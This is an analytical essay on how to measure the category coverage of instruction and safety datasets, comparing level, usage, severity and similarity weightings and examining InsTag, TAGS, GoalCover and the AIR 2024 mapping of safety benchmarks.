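The weakness of weighting parents equally is that the scores also depend on how someone chose the parents. Combining A and B into a single top category with five leaves would change X's score from 73% to 60% and Y's from 42% to 57%. Their leaf scores would stay at 40% and 75%.

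### Weights for whole levels

An auditor can also calculate coverage separately at each level and combine the results. Let C_d be coverage at level d and λ_d the weight of that level.

```
level-weighted coverage = sum over levels of  λ_d × C_d
                          (the weights λ_d add up to 1)
```

With half the weight on the top level and half on the leaves, X scores 70% and Y scores 71%. X overtakes Y when the top level's weight passes 51.2%. An auditor could therefore put whichever they preferred ahead, by setting that weight to 55% for X or 45% for Y, and neither choice would look odd.

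The weights express how serious it is to miss a whole area compared with missing a detail. If Y gained one leaf of A, its score would rise by 19.2 points, with 16.7 for covering a new top category and 2.5 for the leaf itself. A second leaf of A would add only 2.5 points. This makes sense if a model can generalise within an area, because it then learns more from the first examples than from later ones. It makes less sense for a test set, where a model's response to a prompt about one harm may be weak evidence of how it handles a neighbouring harm.

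Research on classification supports giving more weight to the upper levels. Kosmopoulos and colleagues argue that mistaking a document about music for one about food is worse than confusing progressive rock with alternative rock. Some measures they review therefore use the distance between the true and predicted categories, with longer steps near the top of the tree. But *Hierarchical confusion matrix for classification performance evaluation* (2023) points out that weighting the steps creates the problem of how to set the weights.

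With a plain average over levels, the weight of each level depends on how many levels the taxonomy has. *Building a Custom Taxonomy of AI Skills and Tasks* (2026) averages its clustering scores across all levels. If coverage were averaged the same way, the top level would get half the weight in a two-level tree and a quarter in a four-level tree. Adding levels would then reduce the penalty for missing a whole top category, even though nobody had decided that the category mattered less.

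Level weights don't always change a ranking. Clarke and Warwick (1999), in *The taxonomic distinctness measure of biodiversity*, studied nematode worms from 16 localities and habitat types in the United Kingdom. Their measure is the average path length through the taxonomic tree between two species in a sample. When they varied the length of the steps between levels, the relative values for the 16 sets changed little. Values calculated with equal steps had an almost perfectly linear relationship with values calculated with steps proportional to the branching (species per genus, genera per family and so on). PRIMER-e's *Example*, a page about fish surveys that also discusses the nematode study, reports that the conclusions did change when the researchers shortened the steps at the coarsest levels, especially when they removed the highest level.

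X and Y show the same pattern. If the step from a leaf to its parent has length 1 and the step from a parent to the root has length u, the average path between two covered leaves is 2 + 1.5u for X and 2 + 0.27u for Y. X is more spread out for every positive u, and the two are equally spread out when u is zero.

However, this robustness arises partly because average distance doesn't depend directly on how many leaves a dataset covers. A dataset with one leaf from each of A, B and C would have an average path of 2 + 2u and score higher than X, which covers eight leaves. Coverage combined over levels is more sensitive to the weights because it weighs breadth against detail.

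### Weights by use and by severity

Mass coverage weights each leaf by its share of real requests, p_l, which comes from outside the taxonomy. Severity weighting uses a score, s_l, for how bad it would be to have no examples of that leaf.

```
weights by use:         w_l = p_l
weights by severity:    w_l = s_l / (sum of all s_l)
weights by both:        w_l = p_l × s_l / (sum of all p_l × s_l)
```

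Suppose 10% of a service's requests fall in A, 10% in B and 80% in C, spread evenly over the leaves of each. X then has a mass coverage of 36% and Y has 78%, so Y would suit this service better. X would suit a service with 40% of requests in A, 30% in B and 30% in C, where its mass coverage is 76% and Y's is 38%.

Weighting by use treats a gap as important in proportion to the number of requests that fall into it. This is hard to dispute for general instruction data, since adding the most requested missing topic helps the most users. Weighting by use also handles long tails well. At the second level of *ATLAS*, the largest 31% of the 141 categories hold 80% of the repositories, and the smallest half hold 6%. A dataset that covered only that largest 31% would have 80% mass coverage, measured against the same repositories. Splitting a category also cannot raise mass coverage, because the subcategories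 divide their parent's share of requests.

Weighting leaves by use works poorly for harms that are rare but serious. If an auditor gives both leaves of A a severity score of 50 and every other leaf a score of 1, X scores 90% and Y 13%. For safety prompts, severity weighting prevents a dataset from scoring well by covering many minor harms while missing a catastrophic one. It also requires the auditor to state how bad each harm is, whereas equal leaf weights implicitly treat all harms as equally bad.

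Severity scores are hard to choose because people who agree that A is worse may disagree about how much worse. The choice has a large effect, since A's two leaves make up 85% of the total if each scores 50 but 36% if each scores 5. Splitting a leaf can also change the result. If someone divides one leaf of A into five and gives each part the full score of 50, A's total rises from 100 to 300 although the harms are the same. Dividing the original 50 among the parts avoids this. Weighting by both use and severity estimates expected harm if the severity score measures harm per request, but a rare harm then needs a very high score to have much weight.

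### Allowing for similar categories

All these weightings treat two leaves as either identical or entirely different. Ecologists have the same problem with species. *Measuring diversity* (Leinster and Cobbold, 2012) defines a family of measures that also use the similarity between each pair of species. Let a_i be the share of a dataset's items in leaf i, and let Z_ij be the similarity between leaves i and j, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical.

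```
ordinariness of leaf i:   o_i = sum over j of  Z_ij × a_j

diversity of order q
   = [ sum over i of  a_i × o_i^(q−1) ] ^ (1/(1−q))

diversity of order 0
   = sum over i of  a_i / o_i
```

The sums over i include only leaves that have items, and limits define the cases where q is 1 or infinity. Ordinariness is the expected similarity between an item in leaf i and a random item from the dataset. A higher q gives common leaves more influence. The result is an effective number, so a diversity of 4 means the dataset is as diverse as one with four equally common and completely different leaves.

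Suppose X and Y spread their items evenly over the leaves they cover, and leaves with different parents have nothing in common. The table gives diversity of order 0.

| Similarity between leaves of the same parent | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

At a similarity of 0, diversity is the number of covered leaves, and at 1 it is the number of covered top categories. Intermediate values take both levels into account, and X overtakes Y at about 0.11. We can convert these numbers to percentages by dividing them by the diversity of a dataset spread evenly over all 20 leaves. At a similarity of 0.5 that diversity is 4.7, so X scores 92% and Y 61%.

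The main advantage is that merging two identical categories doesn't change the result, and splitting a category into two nearly identical ones changes it only slightly. Leinster and Cobbold give the example of three species that make up 10%, 30% and 60% of a community. Reclassifying the largest as two equally common species doubles the diversity of infinite order from 1.67 to 3.33 if the two are treated as completely dissimilar, but raises it only to 1.75 if their similarity is 0.9.

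Accounting for similarity between species can also reverse a comparison of real data. Leinster and Cobbold compared six butterfly species in the canopy and understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador. When they ignored similarity, the canopy was at least as diverse as the understorey for every q. When they set the similarity to 0.5 for species of the same genus and 0 for species of different genera, as in the third row of the table, the understorey was more diverse for q above about 1. Three of the species belong to one genus, *Memphis*, which made up 72% of the butterflies in the canopy and 41% in the understorey.

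Leinster and Cobbold concede that they chose 0.5 arbitrarily. In response to the charge of subjectivity, they argue that diversity depends on which characteristics matter, and that leaving similarity out also assumes a value for it, zero. Their argument works well for prompts too, since weighting leaves equally treats two kinds of phishing email as having no more in common than phishing and poetry. MIG, a method for selecting instruction data, applies a related idea using a graph of similar labels.

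Adding a category with no items, however, lowers category coverage but leaves diversity unchanged. Diversity measures how varied the existing data is, so an auditor cannot use it to detect that a listed harm is missing unless they divide it by a reference value, as above.

### Branches of unequal depth

So far every branch of the example has had the same depth. Now suppose the taxonomy's writers put the 15 leaves of C into three groups of five. The leaves of C are now at level 3, while those of A and B stay at level 2. Assume that the three leaves of C that X covers are in the same group.

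| Categories counted | Number | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 3 | 100% | 67% |
| Level 2 | 8 | 75% | 50% |
| Level 3 | 15 | 20% | 93% |
| All leaves | 20 | 40% | 75% |

Level 3 no longer contains all the leaves, only those of C, so coverage at that level ignores A and B. Coverage at level 2 counts the two leaves of A and three leaves of B alongside three whole groups of C, each of which contains five leaves.

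The tree in *ATLAS*, a real example, has 36,986 nodes and a maximum depth of 10, but some branches stop much earlier than others. Different kinds of software need different amounts of detail, so this unevenness isn't a defect in itself. Lu, Lyu and colleagues attribute it to how they built the tree. At each node, they gave a language model a sample of the repositories there and the path leading to the node, and the model chose a "splitting dimension", the property used to divide those repositories. Two branches could therefore reach the same kind of distinction at different depths.

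After finishing the tree, the researchers aligned its levels to make the branches comparable. A language model first examined a sample of root-to-leaf paths and identified eight ranks, from the coarsest, "Artifact Nature", to the finest, "Leaf-Level Differentiator". Each splitting dimension received a rank by majority vote over the paths in which it occurred. The software then looked for branches that skipped ranks and for sibling nodes whose dimensions had different ranks. It inserted an intermediate node where a branch skipped a rank, and merged redundant nodes that had only one child and the same rank.

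Alignment inserted 986 pass-through nodes, which carry a branch on to the next level without dividing it, and changed the depth of 14,580 nodes, or 39% of the total. One insertion can change many depths because every node below it moves down a level.

In the example, alignment would add one pass-through node between A and its leaves and another between B and its leaves, which would put all 20 leaves at level 3. Level 2 would then have five categories: the two pass-through nodes and the three groups of C. X would cover three of them (60%) and Y four (80%). Before alignment, X covered 75% of level 2 and Y covered 50%, so adding two nodes that contain no new information would reverse the ranking at that level.

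The new level also changes the average over levels. When the three aligned levels have equal weights, X scores 67% and Y 74%, compared with 70% and 71% with two levels. If the three leaves of C that X covers were in three different groups, X would cover all of level 2 and score 80% to Y's 74%.

Pass-through nodes also distort the percentage if an auditor counts all the nodes in the tree together. A pass-through node has the same items as its parent, so including both counts the same branch twice, whether it is covered or empty. Without the two inserted nodes, X covers 12 of 26 nodes (46%) and Y covers 20 (77%). With them, X covers 14 of 28 (50%) and Y covers 21 (75%).

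In a tree as large as *ATLAS*, pass-through nodes have a small effect on the total. If the 36,986 nodes include the 986 inserted ones, a dataset that covered half of the other 36,000 would score between 48.7% and 51.3% on the full tree, depending on how many of the inserted nodes were in covered branches. The effect at one rank could be much larger if most of the insertions were there.

Lu, Lyu and colleagues removed the inserted nodes before evaluating the quality of their taxonomy. *Inconsistent Node Flattening for Improving Top-down Hierarchical Classification* (2017) takes a similar precaution. It tests methods that remove nodes from a hierarchy, but generally calculates their hierarchical scores on the original hierarchy, so that a method cannot raise its score simply by changing the hierarchy used to calculate it.

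Whether to keep pass-through nodes when measuring coverage depends on which nodes are counted. They are useful in a count at a single level, because without them short branches would drop out or appear as much narrower categories. They should be left out of a count of all nodes. They make no difference to a count of leaves, but that count still gives a broad leaf in a short branch the same weight as a narrow leaf in a long one.

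## Audits of instruction data with automatically generated tags

When a language model tags instruction data without a fixed list, software usually filters and merges the tags afterwards. The number of tags left, which nobody sets in advance, depends on the prompt, the amount of data and the clean-up settings. This number is the denominator when coverage is calculated.

### How InsTag builds its list of tags

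Lu and colleagues published InsTag in 2023 and applied it to 17 open instruction datasets, including ShareGPT (conversations between users and chatbots), Alpaca (52,000 instructions that a language model generated) and LIMA (1,000 examples that people carefully chose). Later tagging methods have reused InsTag's prompt and clean-up steps.

In the tagging step, ChatGPT returns a list of tags for each query, with a short explanation of each tag. For a request to list three healthy breakfast foods, it returned "food recommendation", "quantity" and "health". These describe a task, a constraint on the answer and a subject, so one request can belong to all three categories. The tags then go through four clean-up steps.

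| Step | What it does | Tags left |
|---|---|---|
| Open tagging | ChatGPT writes tags without a fixed list | over 100,000 |
| Frequency filter | Keeps tags with at least 20 occurrences | 8,541 |
| Rule merging | Ignores capitals, special characters and word endings | 7,157 |
| Semantic clustering | Merges tags with similar meanings | 6,587 |
| Association merging | Merges tags that almost always occur together | not given |

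Rule merging turns "Information Retrieval", "information_retrieval" and "information retrieve" into one tag. Semantic clustering uses a model called PhraseBERT to represent each tag as a vector, then groups vectors that lie close together. It merged six phrasings, such as "request for more information" and "specific information request", into "information request". Lu and colleagues describe the clustering threshold as a minimum similarity of 0.05, but it is presumably a maximum distance, because a minimum similarity that low would merge nearly all the tags.

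Association merging combines tags that occur together at least 40 times when one implies the other at least 99% of the time. It produced 1,772 merging rules. One rule merges "loop" and "for loop", so a broad category and a narrow one count as a single tag. The "6.6K tags" figure in the abstract matches the count before this step.

Merging variants of a tag usually raises coverage. A dataset with one of the six phrasings of the tag for an information request covers 17% of that group before merging and 100% after.

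### The filter removes the long tail first

The frequency filter removes more than 91,000 tags, while rule merging and semantic clustering together remove fewer than 2,000. The filter therefore has the largest effect on the coverage denominator. Because it removes rare topics before anyone calculates coverage, a dataset's coverage is the same whether or not it includes them.

InsTag filters out rare tags before it merges similar ones. A filter is useful because many rare tags are odd phrasings of common ones, so coverage of 100,000 raw tags would partly measure how much ChatGPT varies its wording. But if three spellings of a topic occur 15 times each, the filter deletes all three, although the merged tag would have had 45 occurrences and passed. Merging first would keep such topics and still remove the truly rare ones.

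The filter also treats small datasets differently from large ones, because the minimum of 20 applies to the whole collection. It removes a topic with 19 examples in LIMA, nearly 2% of that dataset, if no other dataset contains it, but keeps a topic with 20 examples in Alpaca, which is 0.04% of that dataset.

### Comparing datasets by their tags

Lu and colleagues compared their datasets using the finished tag list and found that larger ones generally covered more tags. The occupancy formula predicts this even for datasets from the same source, so the pattern is weak evidence that the larger datasets draw on a wider range of requests. Rarefying the datasets to a common size would have separated the effect of size from the effect of a wider range of requests.

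OpenChat, which contains about 8,000 conversations from ShareGPT, had high coverage despite its small size. But it also had many tags per item, which by itself raises coverage.

Lu and colleagues also calculated what share of one dataset's tags appear in another, which is category coverage with the first dataset's tags as the reference set. The coding and mathematics datasets shared more tags within their own subjects than with general chat data. Four general datasets, ShareGPT, UltraChat and two versions of WizardLM, contained large shares of the tags in the others, so they pooled these four for their experiments. The pool has 306,044 samples and contains 6,398 of the 6,587 tags (97%).

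### What the 71.9% figure implies

A random subset of 6,000 samples from the pool covered 71.9% of its 6,398 tags, or about 4,600. With an average of 4.48 tags per sample, the subset contains about 26,900 tag assignments, which is 4.2 for every tag on the list. If all tags were equally common, the formula for several tags per item would predict much higher coverage:

```
expected coverage = 1 − exp(−4.48 × 6,000 / 6,398)
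                  = 1 − exp(−4.2)
                  = 98.5%
```

The shortfall of almost 27 percentage points indicates that the list still has a long tail after the filter. Co-occurrence between tags cannot explain the shortfall, because it doesn't change expected coverage. The average tag occurs about 214 times in the pool, but 71.9% is the coverage we would expect if every tag occurred only 64 times.

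We can also estimate how many tags are rare. The subset contains about 2% of the pool, so it misses a tag with 20 occurrences about 67% of the time. If every tag either occurred exactly 20 times or was too common to miss, about 42% of the tags would have to occur only 20 times to produce the observed gap. The real frequencies surely vary more than this, and some tags may occur fewer than 20 times in the pool, because the filter counted occurrences in all 17 datasets.

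The missing tags make up a small share of all tag assignments. The random subset misses a tag that occurs f times in the pool with probability of about 0.98^f, so the expected number of assignments lost from that tag is about f × 0.98^f. This product is small for rare tags, which have few occurrences, and for common tags, which the subset seldom misses. It peaks at about 18.6, when f is near 50. The expected loss across all 6,398 tags is therefore at most about 119,000 of the pool's 1.37 million assignments, or 8.7%. With the pool's tag assignments as the target distribution, the random subset is expected to cover at least 91% of the mass.

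Selection can close the gap in category coverage without adding any samples. Lu and colleagues also built a subset of 6,000 samples that covers all 6,398 tags. They went through the pool from the most-tagged sample to the least and took each one that added a new tag. The samples in this subset average 16.56 tags each, nearly four times the pool's average.

### Coverage with the raw tags restored

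The 71.9% figure would fall if the discarded tags were counted in the denominator, by an amount that depends on how many there were, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The last revision of the preprint by Lu and colleagues (15 August 2023) gives the number of original tags as "larger than 12 thousand" where it describes the tagging and as over 100 thousand where it describes the clean-up.

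The larger figure is more plausible. In *Diversity as a Reward*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same prompt on only 40,000 samples and got 19,585 tags. These must be distinct tags, because the 8,211 samples with at least four tags each already account for more than 32,000 assignments. A collection many times larger should produce far more than 12,000. A total of 12,000 would also mean that 71% of the raw tags occurred at least 20 times, which would be a very high share for open tagging.

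The table shows the random subset's estimated coverage for both totals, under two extreme assumptions about the discarded tags. Each discarded tag must have occurred between 1 and 19 times.

| Raw tags | All discarded tags occur once | All discarded tags occur 19 times |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8% | 35% |
| 12,000 | 52% | 60% |

With 100,000 raw tags, coverage would fall from 71.9% to between 8% and 35%. The lower end is more realistic because rare tags usually include many singletons. If the number of tags with at least f occurrences follows a power law, falling from 100,000 at f = 1 to 8,541 at f = 20, estimated coverage is about 11%.

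These calculations assume that all the raw tags occur in the pool and that the subset covers 71.9% of the 8,541 tags that passed the filter, the same share as after merging. If either assumption is wrong, the estimates are too high. Some raw tags probably occur only in the other 13 datasets, so the subset could not include them, and the subset probably covers a smaller share of the tags before their variants are merged.

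The 11% figure counts misspellings and one-off phrasings as missing categories, so it doesn't show that 71.9% is wrong. But the 71.9% is a share of a tag list that had already shrunk by more than nine tenths.

### Later pipelines and their thresholds

Ling and colleagues reran InsTag as a baseline for their own data selection method. They took 10,000 samples each from datasets of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and tagged them with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Lowercasing the tags and dropping those that occurred fewer than five times reduced the number of tags from 19,585 to 1,948.

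They used this shorter list to select samples with many tags. Their stated rule drops tags that appear fewer times than a set minimum. To select for diversity, they set the minimum to one, which removes no tags under that rule. The same 40,000 samples therefore had two tag lists, one about ten times as long as the other.

A dataset looks more complete when its coverage is measured against the filtered tag list than against the full list. Ling and colleagues drew a random subset of 8,000 samples, a fifth of the data. A subset of that size has a 67% chance of containing a tag that occurs five times in the data and a 59% chance of containing one that occurs four times. It should therefore cover at least 67% of the filtered list but at most 63% of the full list, however the tag frequencies are distributed. These bounds ignore the small effect of merging capitalised variants. If all the discarded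 tags occurred only once, coverage of the full list would be at most about 28%.

In *TACOS*, He, Yu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to tag the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, and it generated more than 50,000 tags. Their clean-up, which included frequency filtering, rule merging and association merging, left fewer than 6,000.

| Pipeline | Data | Tagging model | Raw tags | Tags kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
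| Lu and colleagues | 17 datasets | ChatGPT | over 100,000 | 6,587 |
| Ling and colleagues | 40,000 samples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19,585 | 1,948 |
| He and colleagues | 52,000 samples | GPT-4o | over 50,000 | under 6,000 |

Each pipeline discarded or merged roughly nine in ten of its raw tags, but the remaining lists differ in length by a factor of more than three. GPT-4o produced about twice as many tags per sample as GPT-3.5-Turbo. The data and prompts also differed, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model.

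He and colleagues list uneven tag granularity among the kinds of noise that open tagging introduces. Lu and colleagues had earlier called the same problem uncontrolled granularity. It affects measured coverage because a flat list gives every tag equal weight. Lu and colleagues mention "software development" and "C++ programming" as tags with related meanings. In a taxonomy, C++ programming would come under software development, and an auditor would count either the parent or the child. A flat list counts both, so a single request for a C++ program can cover two categories even though one contains the other.

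A frequency filter reduces the unevenness somewhat, because narrow tags are usually rare, but it can't distinguish a tag that is too specific from an appropriate tag for an unusual topic. He et al. also cluster the remaining tags and replace each one with a representative label for its cluster, so the clustering settings determine the granularity.

### When is a tag fine-grained?

Lu and colleagues call their tags fine-grained, but in the InsTag prompt they ask ChatGPT for "coarse-grained tags" and give "Spelling and Grammar Check" and "Cosplay" as examples. Ling and colleagues copied that wording in 2025. *From Tags to Trees* (2026), which presents a selection method called TAGS, calls Lu and colleagues' tags coarse.

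In InsTag, Lu and colleagues wanted tags finer than broad classes of request, and they mostly tagged what the user wanted done. TAGS tags the knowledge that a request involves. For example, its prompt tags the problem of finding the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60 with "Greatest Common Divisor", "Prime Factorization" and "Euclidean Algorithm". TAGS objects that a label such as "Math" cannot separate matrix decomposition from linear equations. This is a fair objection to that label, but InsTag also has tags as specific as "for loop".

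The TAGS researchers tested the difference on 100 samples, using the language model GPT-4.1 as judge. It rated 78% of the TAGS tagger's labels as fine-grained, compared with 13% for InsTagger, a small model that Lu and colleagues had trained to imitate ChatGPT's tagging. The researchers had instructed the judge to pass labels like "Quick Sort" and fail labels like "Sorting Algorithms". The TAGS tagger was trained on examples written to a similar standard, while InsTagger was trained on tags from ChatGPT, which had been asked for coarse ones. The test therefore shows that each tagger produces the granularity it was trained to produce, but not which granularity suits an audit. It also evaluated InsTagger's tags rather than ChatGPT's original ones.

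The TAGS prompts also limit how narrow a tag can be. A language model proposes tags under a prompt for the smallest meaningful concepts, then checks them under a second prompt for a "middle-level granularity", for up to three rounds. In the check, it should reject "Probability" as too broad and "apply addition in Bayes formula" as too narrow, and accept "Discrete Event Probability". The researchers used this loop to label 53,000 samples and trained their tagger on the results. A few examples in a prompt therefore influence how broad every category in the final scheme is.

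TAGS limits each request to five tags, so N items can cover at most 5N tags. The samples in InsTag's selected subset average more than 15 tags each. Two audits could therefore report different coverage for the same dataset because one tagger can assign more tags per item.

TAGS groups rare tags with similar ones instead of deleting them. The researchers tagged seven million samples, formed 10,000 preliminary clusters and had a language model correct and rename them. They then repeatedly clustered the clusters to build a ten-level tree. An auditor could calculate coverage at any of these levels, so a coverage figure would be meaningless without the level used.

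The researchers then selected training data from Tulu 3, a collection of 939,000 samples that isn't among the sources they cite for the tree. This would allow a stricter test than InsTag's, since a dataset does not automatically cover categories that came from other data. However, TAGS assigns each tag to the most similar leaf, even if no leaf fits well, so a topic missing from the tree would still count towards an existing leaf, and item coverage would always be 100%.

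### Subgoals set by the user

In *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*, Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) present GoalCover, which lets people who want to train a model for a particular purpose decide what the data categories should be. The user states a goal, for example a medical question-answering system, and a language model asks clarifying questions, such as which medical specialties the system should cover. The model then uses the answers to divide the goal into subgoals.

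The answers therefore set the granularity. A user who mentions cardiology may get a subgoal for it, while one who asks for good general medical answers may get only a broad subgoal for clinical reasoning. Like a fixed scheme, GoalCover can detect that a capability is completely missing from the dataset, but only if the user or the language model proposed it.

GoalCover also measures coverage differently. A language model scores how well each sample supports each subgoal, from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (directly demonstrates it), and the dataset's score for a subgoal is the average over all samples:

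```
score for subgoal s
   = (1/N) × sum over samples of  A(i, s)

A(i, s) = how well sample i supports subgoal s (0 to 1)
```

If the score is below a chosen threshold, GoalCover reports a gap and has a language model summarise why samples scored badly. Scores for separate subgoals are more informative than an overall average. On a set of summaries of US congressional bills, the scores were 0.77 for general summarisation, 0.58 for preserving amounts of money and 0.23 for healthcare terminology. Their average of 0.53 looks adequate despite the low healthcare score.

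But the scores also fall as the subgoals become narrower, because most of a broad dataset is irrelevant to any one narrow topic. Suppose each sample fully supports exactly one of k subgoals, and the samples are spread evenly. Every subgoal then scores 1/k, which is 0.5 for two subgoals and 0.1 for ten. With a threshold of 0.2, the same dataset would have no gaps with two subgoals and ten gaps with ten. Adding more data in the same proportions wouldn't change either result.

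An average score can rise even as the amount of useful data falls. In one experiment, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed bills that mentioned money, which left 25.4% of the 5,000 samples. The average healthcare score rose from 0.23 to 0.28, but the sum of the healthcare scores, which reflects how much relevant material there is, fell by about 70%. The sum, or the number of samples above some score, is therefore a better guide to whether there are enough examples to learn from.

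In six experiments, the researchers removed samples with particular keywords and checked whether the matching subgoal's score fell. It fell in all six, and by more than the other subgoals' scores did. They report an average fall of 25.6%, but the six falls in their results average 31.9%. The falls range from 9% for web frameworks in a coding dataset to 91% for healthcare terminology.

The experiments show that removing relevant content changes the scores. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues argue that the results also indirectly support the division into subgoals, since overlapping subgoals would not have separated so cleanly. This argument is weak because the researchers wrote the subgoals for these tests themselves and chose keywords to match. They also ran no user study, so it is unknown whether two people with the same goal would end up with similar subgoals.

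GoalCover calls a language model once for every pair of sample and subgoal, which limits how fine the subgoals can be. With 5,000 samples, three subgoals take 15,000 calls and 30 would take 150,000. Open tagging takes about one call per request, however many tags the list contains.

By definition, the subgoals should not overlap, but they did in an experiment on summaries of financial reports. The researchers used ten subgoals that described types of input, such as very long documents, government fiscal updates and reports with conflicting signals. A very long fiscal update with conflicting signals belongs to three of the ten, much as the breakfast request had three tags. The 256 test documents had 715 subgoal memberships, or about 2.8 each.

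## Audits of safety data against fixed risk hierarchies

A fixed list of harms suits a safety audit better than tags taken from the data, because it can include harms that the data lacks. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used one such list, AIR 2024, which researchers had compiled by hand from eight government frameworks in the European Union, the United States and China, and from 16 policies from nine AI companies.

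The AIR 2024 hierarchy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. The broadest four are system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. Automated Decision-Making is one of the 45 third-level categories, and one of the fourth-level categories under it covers deciding whether someone qualifies for credit.

### Three benchmarks and 45 categories

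Zeng and colleagues mapped three safety benchmarks onto the 45 categories. Each benchmark is a set of prompts that tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The prompt counts in the table come from the survey of earlier benchmarks in *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), and the emphases come from the workshop version of *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

| Benchmark | Prompts | Categories covered, out of 45 | Coverage | Emphasis |
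|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 330 | 23 | 51% | Fraud, adult content, privacy |
| HarmBench | 510 | 12 | 27% | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
| SALAD-Bench | about 21,000 | 32 | 71% | Toxic content, defamation, representational harms |

The paper gives HarmBench's coverage as 26%, but 12/45 rounds to 27%. HarmBench has more prompts than HEx-PHI and covers about half as many categories, so the number of prompts doesn't explain its low score. Its builders concentrated on catastrophic risks, so its low coverage is not a flaw.

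Of the 45 categories, 21 appear in at most one of the three benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues name eight that appear in none: Automated Decision-Making, Non-consensual Nudity, Deterring Democratic Participation, Disrupting Social Order, Unfair Market Practices, Sowing Division, and two categories for discrimination. Pooling the benchmarks would not help much, because SALAD-Bench alone covers 32 categories (71%) and all three together cover at most 37 (82%).

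The published totals also limit how much the benchmarks overlap. Let n_j be the number of categories that exactly j of the benchmarks cover.

```
n_0 + n_1 = 21
n_2 + n_3 = 24
n_1 + 2 × n_2 + 3 × n_3 = 23 + 12 + 32 = 67

so  n_1 + n_3 = 19
```

Since n_0 is between 8 and 13, n_3 is between 6 and 11. One can therefore compare a model's results across all three benchmarks in at most 11 of the 45 categories.

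The most useful result is probably the absence of Automated Decision-Making, a risk category that laws or policies in all three jurisdictions mention. The gap also hid a weakness in the models of the time. When Zeng and colleagues wrote prompts for this category and tested 22 models, most of the models decided whether a person qualified for financing without warning against relying on the answer.

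Whether all three benchmarks omit discrimination is less certain. The 2025 conference version of *AIR-BENCH 2024* by Zeng, Yang and colleagues drops the two discrimination categories from the list of eight absent categories but reports the same coverage for each benchmark. If a benchmark had gained a category, its count should have risen. The most likely explanation is that the counts were right and the earlier list was wrong.

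All of this dates from 2024 and doesn't describe later benchmarks.

### Would another level have given a different result?

Zeng and colleagues chose the level with 45 categories as "a balance between specificity and generality". They argue that broader categories would be too coarse for a meaningful comparison and that narrower ones might make the mapping inaccurate.

The natural test is to recalculate coverage at the other levels. We cannot do this exactly, because the mapping appears only in charts and the results for individual categories are illegible. But the taxonomy shows how the 45 categories fall into 16 groups, so we can calculate limits on coverage.

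The groups range in size from one category (self-harm, for example) to six (violence, weapons and extremist groups). A benchmark reaches the fewest groups if its categories are all in the largest ones. Excluding the eight categories missing from every benchmark, the six largest groups contain 22 categories, so HEx-PHI's 23 reach at least seven groups. HarmBench's 12 reach at least three. No benchmark can reach more than 15 groups, because discrimination, one of the eight missing categories, is a group of its own. SALAD-Bench lacks only five of the other 37 categories. Those gaps can leave it with no categories in at most four more groups, so it reaches at least 11. If the 2025 list is right, the maximum for HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench is 16.

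The benchmarks' own category names narrow the range of possible coverage. HEx-PHI has 11 categories, including malware, child abuse content, political campaigning and privacy violations, and their names match at least 11 of the 16 groups. The names of HarmBench's seven categories match at least five.

| Level | HEx-PHI | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 categories, published | 51% | 27% | 71% |
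| 16 categories, limits from the counts | 44–94% | 19–75% | 69–94% |
| 16 categories, limits after matching names | 69–94% | 31–75% | 69–94% |
| 4 categories, after matching names | 100% | 100% | at least 75% |

At the top level, HEx-PHI and HarmBench appear to cover all four categories. SALAD-Bench would miss a category only if none of its 21,000 prompts concerned computer security, unsafe autonomous systems or advice in regulated industries, which is hard to believe. An audit at this level would almost certainly have given all three benchmarks 100%, so Zeng and colleagues were right to reject that level.

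Zeng and colleagues' case against using 16 categories is weaker. At that level, HEx-PHI's coverage would rise by at least 18 percentage points and could equal or exceed SALAD-Bench's. We therefore know how the benchmarks rank only at the level Zeng and colleagues chose.

With 314 leaves, dataset size would affect coverage. If prompts fell at random into equally likely leaves, the occupancy formula predicts that HEx-PHI's 330 prompts would cover 65% of them and HarmBench's 510 would cover 80%, so a low score could simply reflect a small benchmark. With 45 equally likely categories, both would cover more than 99.9%. Even if the probabilities were proportional to 1/rank, we would expect about three empty categories in HEx-PHI and one in HarmBench, but they have 22 and 33. The gaps at the 45-category level must therefore come from what the builders chose to include, which is a better argument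 for using 45 categories than the one in the paper.

The leaves are also spread unevenly. Discrimination has 60 leaves, in a grid of three activities by 20 protected characteristics, and privacy has 72, in an eight-by-nine grid. Together these two subjects make up 4 of the 45 categories (9%) but 132 of the 314 leaves (42%). A benchmark with no prompts on discrimination would lose 4 percentage points of coverage measured by category and 19 measured by leaf, so the discrepancy between the 2024 and 2025 lists would matter far more at the leaf level.

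### Coverage by construction

Zeng and colleagues then built their own benchmark, AIR-Bench, which has prompts for all 314 leaves of AIR 2024 and therefore covers 100% of it at every level. Each leaf has between five and ten prompts, which language models drafted and people revised.

Any dataset that someone writes to fill a taxonomy gets the same score on that taxonomy. I'll call this coverage by construction.

 

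| Benchmark | Prompts | Narrowest categories in its own taxonomy | Average prompts per category | Coverage of its own taxonomy | Coverage of AIR 2024 (45 categories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 330 | 11 | 30 | 100% | 51% |
| HarmBench | 510 | 22 | 23 | 100% | 27% |
| SALAD-Bench | about 21,000 | 65 | about 320 | 100% | 71% |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 44 | 10 | 100% | – |
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 314 | 18 | 100% | 100% |

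The 100% figures show that the builders covered every category they set out to cover. A benchmark with a single category would also score 100%, so the figures aren't evidence that one benchmark is broader than another.

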